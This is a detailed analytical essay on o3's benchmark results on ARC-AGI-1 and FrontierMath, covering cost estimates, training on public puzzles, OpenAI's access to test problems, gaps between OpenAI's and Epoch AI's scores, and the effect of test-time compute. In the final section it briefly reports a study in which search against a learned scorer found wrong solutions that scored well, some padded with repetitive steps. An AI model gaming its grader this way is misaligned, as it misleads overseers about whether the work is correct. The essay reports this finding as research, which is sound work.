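| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public evaluation tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra computation went entirely into more attempts. A single o3 attempt was about two and a half times as long as one by o1 at its high setting.

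One right answer among the 1,024 attempts was not enough for o3 to get credit. OpenAI did not publish how it combined the attempts, but Lambert and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell both thought that it took the most common answer. If they did go to a vote, the result is much stronger than one right answer in a thousand tries would be. Mitchell (2024) also explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that a test of 100 tasks can produce a score like 75.7% because some tasks have more than one test grid.

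Mitchell also warned that 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions. Chance matters when comparing o3 with the average person, whose measured score varies from study to study, but it can't explain o3's 41-point lead over o1 at its high setting.

With 1,024 attempts, o3 also passed the 85% target ARC Prize had set for its grand prize. It could not win because the competition excluded commercial models. It still failed 34 of the 400 public tasks, some of them easy for people.

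### Three estimates of the cost

*We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, calling o3 "the most expensive model ever at test-time". o3 was not yet on sale and nobody outside OpenAI knew its price, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the token counts by the price of whichever OpenAI model seemed closest. It has changed its choice of model twice.

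| Estimate | Price used, per million tokens | Per task, 6 attempts | Per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | o1, $60 | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro, $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro, $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

At first ARC Prize published a cost only for the smaller run, $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, and said that pricing for the larger one was undecided. The estimate rose tenfold in March because the reference model changed from o1 to o1-pro, which costs ten times as much per token, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the test-time compute involved, but still a proxy, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. News coverage such as Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more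 than you think*, presented the new figure as a correction, although only the assumed price had changed and not the number of tokens o3 had used.

Even the latest figures may be too high. Lambert cited a report that o1-pro makes several attempts at each question and picks the most common answer. If so, its price per token already covers the parallel attempts, and multiplying it by a token count that includes every attempt counts their cost twice. The same could be true of o3-pro. All these figures are also retail prices, which can be very different from OpenAI's computing costs.

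ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. At the December 2025 prices, o3 cost about five times as much as a person with six attempts and about 900 times as much with 1,024. The price also decides whether o3 held an official record. ARC Prize's public leaderboard allowed at most $10,000 for the 500 public and semi-private tasks together. At the first price, the six-attempt run cost about $8,700 and qualified for first place. At the latest price, it would have cost about $11,600 and narrowly missed. (ARC Prize's table still shows $167 per task for that run on the public set. This matches the March price, and the later one would give about $22.)

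### Chollet's explanation

Chollet, who designed the puzzles, called o3's score a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. To explain it, he argued that conventional language models store millions of small programs, or patterns for turning one kind of text into another. In his account, a model responds to a prompt by retrieving the matching program and applying it. With enough training data, this can make a model very skilled at known tasks, but it fails on a puzzle that matches no stored program. Solving such a puzzle requires combining the stored pieces into a new program.

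Chollet thought that o3 did this while it was answering. In his account, it wrote many candidate chains of thought, each in effect a program in plain language, and searched among them for one that solved the puzzle. A second model judged which lines of reasoning were promising, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero evaluates positions as it searches for a move. He saw two weaknesses in the method. A plain-language program can't be run on the puzzle's examples to see whether it works, so the system has to rely on the second model's judgment, which can be wrong. He also believed that the system had learned from chains of thought that human experts had labelled, which would limit how far it could improve without their help.

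From this Chollet concluded that more computation with GPT-4 could not have produced such results. Greenblatt's 43% with GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, though he supplied the search from outside the model. If Chollet was right that o3 had search built in, that would be a difference in kind.

Chollet said that his description of the mechanism was speculation, and statements from OpenAI's staff suggest a simpler one. In a comment collected in Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My*, McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling up that training. Lambert argued that the token counts fit this account. About 56,000 tokens is a plausible length for one uninterrupted chain of thought, so a model could write 1,024 of them and vote on the answer without any search procedure. He thought the simplest explanation was that o3 used o1's method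 on a larger scale, possibly with a larger underlying model.

Attempts were equally long at the two settings, which also fits independent attempts better than a search that grows with its budget. In January, ARC Prize still listed o3 under "search + sampling" and o1 under "no search". ARC Prize later explained in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that OpenAI had told it to set a separate number of samples for o3. This confirms that o3 used sampling, but its use of search remains a guess.

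The dispute bears on whether o3 belongs to the same trend as o1. If OpenAI had added a new search mechanism, o3's score might be a separate one-time gain. If it had scaled up o1's training, o3 continued the trend, and further scaling could be expected to raise scores again. Mowshowitz thought much of the gain would be hard to repeat because OpenAI had achieved it partly by spending over $1,000 on a puzzle, and few questions are worth ten or a hundred times that. Jason Wei of OpenAI had cited the three months between o1 and o3 as a sign of how fast the new method would progress. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing and o3 before it.

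The jump may also partly reflect an improved ability to process large grids. The models receive each grid as text, one digit per cell, and Mikel Bober-Irizar, who studied o3's mistakes, found that language models get much worse as the grids get larger, while people do not. When he tested o1-mini on enlarged versions of the puzzles, it solved 80% fewer of them, although the rules were the same. He thinks o3 was the first model that could handle grids of the usual size reliably. If so, a model that improved steadily at processing larger grids would fail most puzzles until it could keep track of a typical one, and then its score would rise sharply. Grid size can't fully explain the jump, since o1's score rose with its reasoning setting while the grids stayed the same size, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a sudden rise in score as a sudden gain in abstract reasoning.

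### Training on the public puzzles

ARC Prize's chart of the results labelled o3 "tuned". OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the model's training data included 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles, but had shared no more detail. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much of the score depended on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said this raised serious questions about the announcement and argued that a truly general system would not need to practise on the training puzzles.

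Rhythm Garg, a researcher at OpenAI, answered that the model was the same general one OpenAI had used for all its o3 results, that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that OpenAI had not tuned the final version for ARC-AGI. He also said the team had not been thinking about the test while training o3. These statements leave open whether o3 had practised solving the 300 puzzles by reinforcement learning or had only read them.

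The rules allowed o3 to be trained on the public training set, which exists so that developers can teach a system the format. Mowshowitz pointed out that the previous record holders had trained on far larger collections of artificial puzzles, and he thought it was to o3's credit that it used 300 examples and a one-line instruction. Mitchell was less comfortable, because she had valued ARC as a test whose solver was supposed to need hardly any training on the domain, few examples per puzzle and little computation. The winning entries of 2024 had broken all three assumptions, and o3 broke at least the one about computation.

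Both sides can be right because they are comparing o3 with different systems. Training on ARC puzzles gave o3 no advantage over the specialised competition entries, which had also trained on them, but it may have given o3 a large advantage over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models had probably seen the public puzzles on the internet, but nobody has reported that their developers trained them to solve the puzzles.

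The scores give little sign that o3 had memorized answers. With six attempts, it scored seven points higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, and with 1,024 attempts, four points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was also seven points. Practice on the 300 puzzles could have taught o3 the style of the test, such as which kinds of rule come up and how to lay out a grid. That would help on the semi-private tasks too, so comparing the two scores can't detect it. Mitchell wanted to see tests on variants of the same puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings. She recalled a neural network that had mastered the video game Breakout and then failed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

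### The released model

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize has since called o3-preview. ARC Prize's retest, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), found that the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low setting and 53% at medium. The medium score is slightly understated because seven of the 100 tasks returned no result and ARC Prize counted them as wrong.

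At the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because easier puzzles tended to finish first, so the 37 were not a fair sample. The full score it published later was lower, at 60.8%.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that, unlike the earlier version, the released model handled images as well as text, was adjusted for use in chat and other products, and had less test-time compute available. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller. With so many changes at once, nobody can attribute the drop from 75.7% to 53% or 61% to a single cause.

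The number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain the preview's advantage. OpenAI's o3-pro, a later and more expensive version of the released model, scored 59.3% at $4.16 per task, while o3 at its high setting scored 60.8% at $0.50. Spending about eight times as much on the released model did not raise its score, so the preview's advantage probably came at least partly from the model itself, meaning its size or its practice on the 300 puzzles. This inference assumes that o3-pro's extra cost comes from something like the preview's repeated attempts, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

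The released o3 is the fairer basis for judging the trend, because OpenAI had not trained it on the puzzles directly and customers could use it. With both models at their highest settings, it scored 26 points above o1 and cost less than half as much per task.

### How far o3 stood above the two earlier trends

Even the released o3 was far ahead of other language models used on their own, but the size of the lead depends on how the earlier trend is drawn. In Knoop's list, GPT-4 scored 2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifteen months later, scored 14%, a gain of about 1.7 a year in log-odds. Continuing that line gives 27% for December 2024 and 39% for April 2025, which puts the preview's 75.7% about 15 months ahead of the line and the released model's 60.8% about six months ahead. If the line is drawn from GPT-4 through GPT-4o's 5% instead, it reaches only about 8% by December 2024, and the preview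 was more than four years ahead. Both lines are uncertain because GPT-4's 2% is about two puzzles.

The scores of later conventional models suggest that the steeper line rose too fast. In the ARC Prize results from mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 4.4%, far below 39%. Conventional models had apparently stopped improving on this test, or had never improved as fast as Claude's score implied. Most of the released o3's lead over them is therefore a real break from the trend. It came in steps over seven months, from o1-preview's 18% to o1's 35% to o3's 61%.

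Specialised systems had scored much higher. MindsAI reached 55.5% in November 2024 on the private tasks. These are not the same 100 puzzles, but they are comparable enough to show that the released o3 did only about as well as MindsAI, the best single entry. MindsAI also had a budget of around ten cents per task. The o3 preview beat it by 20 points with six attempts, at about 260 times the cost.

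The specialised systems had already broken their own trend before o3 appeared. Their record rose by 0.7 in log-odds between 2020 and late 2023, from 20% to 33%, and by another 0.9 during 2024 alone. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of the cheap competition entries could score 81% on the private tasks, between o3-preview's two scores. It did not explain how the ensemble chose among its members' answers. If a task counted as solved whenever any member solved it, no working system could have reached that score.

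The released o3 only matched the best specialised systems on ARC-AGI-1, so its score was not a jump in the record. But those systems could do nothing except solve the puzzles, while o3 was a general-purpose model that also answered science questions and wrote software. It also did without the puzzle-specific training and search that they depended on.

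## December 2024 to April 2025: o3 on research-level mathematics

When OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, it also reported scores on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-1. Willison (2024) recorded them in *Live blog* during the livestream. o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, against 78.0% for o1. The o1 scores come from a majority vote over 64 attempts, so the o3 scores probably come from a vote as well. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the public could not yet use the model to check them.

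On the AIME, o3 missed one problem out of 30, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks*, while o1 had missed five. The gain is 1.8 in log-odds, about half of o1's gain over GPT-4o under the same vote. A second mistake would have cut it to 1.0, so the exam was close to saturation, where a test stops separating strong models. On GPQA Diamond, o3 got about 19 more questions right than o1, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds after correcting for guessing, compared with o1's gain of 1.2 over GPT-4o. On both tests, o3's gain over o1 was at least half as large as o1's gain over GPT-4o, and it came three months after OpenAI published o1's scores.

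The FrontierMath result drew the most attention, because o3 scored 25.2% against a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI's chart showed this as two bars, a dark one ending at about 7% and a light one ending at 25.2%, with no explanation of the difference. A LessWrong post titled *o3* guessed that the dark bar was a single attempt and the light bar the most common answer among about 128 attempts. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* put the numbers at six attempts for the dark bar and about a thousand for the light one, as on ARC-AGI-1. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in 2025 that Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant either. If the dark bar was a single attempt, 7% is fairer to compare with the earlier 2%.

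### What a score of 25% meant

Epoch AI sorts the FrontierMath problems into tiers of difficulty. Glazer's description of the November 2024 set, which the *o3* post quotes, had three:

- Tier 1, a quarter of the problems, was in the style of undergraduate work or the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- Tier 2, half of the problems, was at the level of a graduate qualifying exam.
- Tier 3, the last quarter, was suited to someone starting out in research.

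A model that solved every Tier 1 problem and nothing else would therefore have scored 25%. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in 2025, after OpenAI had tested o3. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI's current description of the benchmark, uses the words "research-level mathematics" only for Tier 4.

The tiers were not widely known on the day of the announcement, and many mathematicians had assumed the test was much harder. Terence Tao, who had seen some of the harder problems before the launch, had expected that AI would not solve them for several years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote on his Xena blog on December 22 that the score had shocked him, since he had thought AI was working at roughly undergraduate level. He was less shocked after learning that a quarter of the problems were undergraduate-style, but he would not have described any of the five published sample problems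 that way, so he could not tell how hard the hidden ones were. He also noted that mathematicians spend most of their time proving theorems, whereas FrontierMath asks for a number or some other definite answer.

That format matters because finding an answer can be much easier than proving it. A solver can work out small cases by computer, spot a pattern and extrapolate without knowing why the pattern holds. The mathematician Daniel Litt made this point in a video for Epoch AI, and Buzzard repeated it in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Epoch AI had asked its contributors for problems whose answers are hard to guess this way, but one contributor thought some submissions met this requirement much better than others.

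*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former IMO silver medallist working at the European AI Office, raised the most detailed doubts and explained why o3's 25% score had first alarmed him and later did not. The day after the announcement, Glazer had told him that he expected o3 to "crush the IMO". He could not test o3, so he tested the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI had reported an even higher FrontierMath score. It solved none of the recent IMO problems he tried. It also failed, every time he asked, on a Hungarian school competition problem about a grasshopper jumping along the number line, which four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved in December.

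He suspected that many FrontierMath problems, like many AIME problems, need long and careful calculation more than a new idea. He had less evidence for o3 itself, and he used o3-mini through the ordinary chat interface, with far less computation than OpenAI had used. Glazer answered that in OpenAI's high-scoring run, o3-mini went back and forth at great length, caught many of its own errors and backtracked until it settled on a solution. This process falls short of writing proofs but is not blind guessing.

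Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a later competition at MIT for about forty strong undergraduates and specialists. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 problems, with internet access but no AI. Each team solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The teams' combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, solved 22%.

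To turn this into a baseline for the whole benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier and got 30% for the average team and 52% for all the teams together. The same reweighting would have given o4-mini 37%, though it scored only 19% on the full benchmark, so the method probably inflates scores. If it inflated the human scores by the same factor, the baseline would be 15 to 27%. A score of 25% would then be about what a good team manages in an afternoon. The problems come from more fields than any one mathematician knows, so a language model benefits from its breadth of knowledge, which is different from the ability to do research.

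Some mathematicians who worked closely with the models were more impressed. Ken Ono, a University of Virginia mathematician and Epoch AI consultant, called o4-mini's results "frightening", according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*. Others at the same event singled out its literature searches, which found obscure but critical papers.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

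OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems after the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, though readers of the launch announcement in November 2024 had reason to think that no AI developer had seen the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and had the statements and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any developer's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

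Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. On December 20 it added a one-sentence acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the fifth version of its paper, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch AI did not yet disclose who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI did not do so consistently, and many of the more than 60 mathematicians did not know.

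In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained about this on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Critics were not reassured, and Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when he published, but Nat McAleese of OpenAI said on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3.

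Access to the problems can help a developer even if it never trains on them. OpenAI could have scored many versions of a model on FrontierMath and kept whatever worked best, which no other company could do. It had little time to do this before o3, though, because Epoch AI hired Glazer to work on the collection only in September 2024, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI announced o3 in December.

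Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. In January 2025 this set was still unfinished. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported its December score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems.

### Later models on the held-out problems

Epoch AI has since published comparisons for several OpenAI models. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with the other 53 held out. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20. The results for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5.2 Pro come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

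| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved among the held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI had, but on Tier 4 all three models did worse on them. Epoch AI found no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's result that the model had been over-fitted to these particular problems. The three rows are not independent evidence, because the models attempted the same 48 problems and tend to solve the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier, which could hide a small advantage on the others.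 Running the same comparison on models from Google or Anthropic, whose developers have seen neither group, would show whether the held-out problems are easier.

On Tiers 1 to 3 the gap is reversed, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems OpenAI had. With only 53 held-out problems, the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. OpenAI's scores therefore do not seem to rest mainly on memorised answers, at least for these models, but an advantage of a few points would be too small to detect in data like these.

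The comparison also cannot detect the subtler use of the problems. If OpenAI chose among versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores, the chosen version would probably do better on the held-out problems too, because they resemble the rest. None of this tests o3 directly. A model that solves 10% of the problems would be expected to solve about five of the 53 held-out ones, too few for a useful comparison.

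### Epoch AI's own tests

OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025 and reported that, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of Tier 3 problems. OpenAI called these numbers provisional. Epoch AI tested the same model with its own software and got 11%. It then tested the released o3 and published the result on April 18, 2025, two days after the release. Megan Crouse of TechRepublic (2025) reported that o3 scored about 10% on that test.

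Epoch AI's set has 290 problems and OpenAI's has 180. If the problems are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is 1.8 percentage points for a score of 10% on 290 problems and 3.2 for 25% on 180. The ranges below are 95% intervals from a slightly more accurate formula.

| Model and tester | Score | Problems | Solved, about | 95% range |
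|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, OpenAI | 25% | 180 | 45 | 19–32% |
| Released o3, Epoch AI | 10% | 290 | 29 | 7–14% |
| o3-mini, OpenAI | 32% | 180 | 58 | 26–39% |
| o3-mini, Epoch AI | 11% | 290 | 32 | 8–15% |

The ranges don't overlap for either model. The difference between the two o3 scores is about four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

### Why the scores differed

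Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness (the software around the model during a test) or more test-time compute, or the results may differ because the problems were different. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could not tell which of these applied. The figures it has published since then make it possible to narrow them down.

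The change of problems explains only a small part. OpenAI used the set of November 2024, and Epoch AI used the set of February 2025, in which the shares of the three tiers had moved from 25, 50 and 25% to 20, 40 and 40%. Suppose a model scored *A* on the old set and *c* on Tier 3. If its score within each tier stayed the same, its score on the new set would be

0.8*A* + 0.2*c*.

Even if o3 had solved nothing in Tier 3, the new mix of tiers would have lowered its score only from 25% to 20%. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini, 32% overall and 28% on Tier 3, imply a score of 31% on the new mix. The change in mix accounts for at most five points of the 15-point gap for o3 and about one point of the 21-point gap for o3-mini. The added problems could also have been harder than the old ones in the same tier, but they would have to be much harder to explain the rest of the gaps.

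For o3, the change of model between December and April is a better explanation. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version to be cheaper to run and more useful in general. But o3-mini has an even wider gap, and OpenAI published its 32% score for the model it was releasing, so something other than a change of model must also be able to produce a threefold difference.

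Glazer's account suggests that the gap came from test-time compute. OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run used much longer reasoning than customers could get, and he was fairly sure that no public setting could reproduce it. He noted that both announcements contained two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. OpenAI put the larger number in its headline. Epoch AI's results, 10% for o3 and 11% for o3-mini, are close to the lower scores, and the 7% on OpenAI's December chart falls at the edge of Epoch AI's range for the released o3. On this evidence, OpenAI and Epoch AI may have disagreed very little about what the models could do with an ordinary amount of compute.

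Until November 2025, Epoch AI's harness also had a fairly tight limit of 100,000 tokens per problem, counting both input and output. The o3 preview had averaged 56,000 tokens in a single attempt at an ARC puzzle. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with ten times the token budget. GPT-5 had hit the old limit on only 3% of problems, so some of that gain may be luck.

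Repeated attempts had a larger effect. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and o4-mini solved 33% at least once in 20 runs. A system that makes many attempts and picks the right answer reliably could do much better than any single run. Guessing barely helps on this test, so a problem solved once in 32 attempts is usually one the model can sometimes solve. These figures are upper limits on what such a system could score, because a majority vote would miss most of the problems that a model solves only rarely. OpenAI has not said how it arrived at 25.2%. No whole number of problems out of 180 gives that figure (45 gives 25.0% and 46 gives 25.6%), so it may be an average over several runs.

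Memorised solutions probably don't explain the gap. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of Epoch AI's 290 problems, and a model that had learned those answers in training should give them under any harness, including one that uses little compute. Yet o3-mini solved only 11%. The held-out comparisons are weak evidence about December 2024, but this result concerns o3-mini, one of the two disputed models. It does not show whether OpenAI tuned its harness on the problems.

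Tao said in July 2025, about AI results on the IMO, that what AI can do depends on the testing methodology, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported. Test conditions changed o3's score on FrontierMath by a factor of two and a half.

### The jump measured independently

With Epoch AI's figure of 10%, the rise from the earlier record of 2% is eight percentage points instead of 23, or fivefold instead of more than twelvefold. The gain in log-odds falls from 2.8 to 1.7, and the uncertainty in o3's score alone gives a range of 1.3 to 2.1. The 2% baseline is also uncertain, because it represents only a handful of problems and Epoch AI measured it in 2024 with different software. Both scores come from the test as it was before Epoch AI corrected it in 2026, and its errors probably lowered every score.

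A fivefold rise in five months is still much faster than anything conventional models had shown on this test. The best model in Epoch AI's April results was o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model that OpenAI released on the same day as o3. It scored between 15% and 19% depending on the setting. The best score under Epoch AI's conditions therefore rose from 2% to as much as 19%, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds. That is most of the jump OpenAI had announced in December, but it came four months later and from a model that anyone could use.

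In its April release post, OpenAI (2025) attributed the progress to scale. It wrote that o3 had used about ten times as much computation as before in both training and reasoning, and that the model's performance kept improving when it was allowed to think longer.

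## How much of the jump came from longer thinking at test time

Both o1 and o3 scored higher when OpenAI let them use more computation per question. Part of their lead over conventional models may therefore have come from extra computation, and only the rest from better models. If computation explained the whole lead, anyone could have matched o1 by using more of it with GPT-4o.

### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

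The most direct way for a model to think longer at test time is to write a longer chain of thought, which gives it room to check a step, find a mistake or start again. The length is limited because a model can handle only a certain amount of text at once.

Majority voting instead uses compute for separate attempts, with some randomness so that they differ. The attempts can run at the same time, but none can build on another.

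Scoring also starts from many attempts, but a program or a second model rates each one and the system returns the best. Some questions come with an exact check, such as the worked examples that Greenblatt used on ARC puzzles. For other questions, a developer can train a model to predict whether a solution is right, as OpenAI did for o1's re-ranked AIME score.

A small example shows when voting works. Suppose a model only ever gives two answers to some problem, the right one 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. With three attempts, the vote is right whenever at least two of them are, which has probability

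0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over 64 attempts is right about 95% of the time. If those rates are reversed, the vote is right 35% of the time with three attempts and about 5% with 64, because more attempts make the most common answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong.

The right answer can win a vote without an outright majority, however, because wrong attempts may scatter across the 1,000 possible AIME answers. If 10% of attempts are right and the rest spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, the right answer wins a vote among 64 attempts more than 80% of the time.

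A scorer needs only one right attempt to choose from. If 5% of attempts are right, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one, and success then depends on whether the scorer picks it. OpenAI measured how much selection helps by testing a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, the system scored 213 points when it chose programs using test cases and a learned scorer, against an average of 156 when submissions were picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's own grader did the checking.

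### Extra attempts at GPT-4o

On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o scored four percentage points higher with a vote among 64 attempts than with a single attempt, while o1 scored 65 percentage points higher than GPT-4o when each model made a single attempt.

That comparison would be unfair if one o1 attempt used far more compute than 64 attempts by GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish token counts for o1 on the AIME, but Anthropic's models give a rough guide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, can answer with or without a long chain of thought. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg found that without long chains it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using long chains multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1's chains were longer than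 GPT-4o's by a similar factor, the 64 votes used at least as many tokens as one o1 attempt and produced a sixteenth of the gain.

On GPQA Diamond, voting added 5.5 points to GPT-4o's score and 0.7 to the full o1's, so o1's lead shrank only from 27 points to 22. Extra attempts by GPT-4o could not have produced the jump on either test, at least when voting was the only way to choose an answer. The exception is ARC-AGI-1, where Greenblatt used an exact check to choose among attempts, and extra attempts raised GPT-4o's score to 43%, higher than the full o1's.

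### The return on ten times the compute

The gains are easier to compare as points per tenfold increase in compute. If a score rises from *s*₁ to *s*₂ when compute grows by a factor *k*, the gain per tenfold increase is (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/log₁₀ *k*. The o3 preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by 11.8 points with 172 times the compute. The base-10 logarithm of 172 is 2.24, so each tenfold increase added about 5.3 points.

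| Model and test | Extra compute | Score | Factor | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | vote of 64 | 9.3% to 13.4% | 64 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | vote of 64 | 50.6% to 56.1% | 64 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| o1, AIME | vote of 64 | 74.4% to 83.3% | 64 | 4.9 | 0.30 |
| o1, AIME | 1,000 attempts, scorer | 74.4% to about 93% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.5 |
| o1, GPQA Diamond | vote of 64 | 77.3% to 78.0% | 64 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
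| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 to 1,024 attempts | 75.7% to 87.5% | 172 | 5.3 | 0.36 |
| o1, ARC-AGI-1 | longer chain | 20.5% to 35% | 3.1 | 29 | 1.5 |

Lengthening o1's chain of thought from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens (last row) raised its score about four times as much, in log-odds per tenfold increase, as giving the o3 preview more attempts. The 29-point figure is rough because it comes from 100 tasks and a threefold range, and chains at o1's low setting may have been so short that any extension helped a lot. The factor of 1,000 also leaves out the compute used to run the scorer. Still, additional attempts added no more than about six points per tenfold increase in any of these cases.

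OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, but ARC Prize noted that Greenblatt's search and brute-force search do the same. An earlier essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought), concludes that such a chart can hardly distinguish o1 from brute force. Ord guessed that o1 did better, since it would otherwise not have taken so long to develop. The accuracy gained for a given increase in compute is more informative than the shape of the line.

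### Controlled studies

A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested how far test-time compute can replace training. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models and 500 problems from MATH. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often it succeeded.

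The researchers trained a scorer that rates each step of a solution by estimating how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. They also trained a version of the model to revise its own earlier answers. Revising in sequence narrowly beat making the same number of separate attempts. But on its own, the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers had to use a vote or the scorer to pick the best answer in each sequence.

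When the system searched step by step for solutions the scorer rated highly, using more compute made it worse on easy problems. It began to find solutions that scored well but were wrong, some padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. Choosing the best method for each difficulty group matched the results of making many attempts and using the scorer to choose among them, with up to four times less compute (for example, 64 attempts' worth instead of 256). That figure overstates the savings because it leaves out the compute needed to estimate how hard a problem is.

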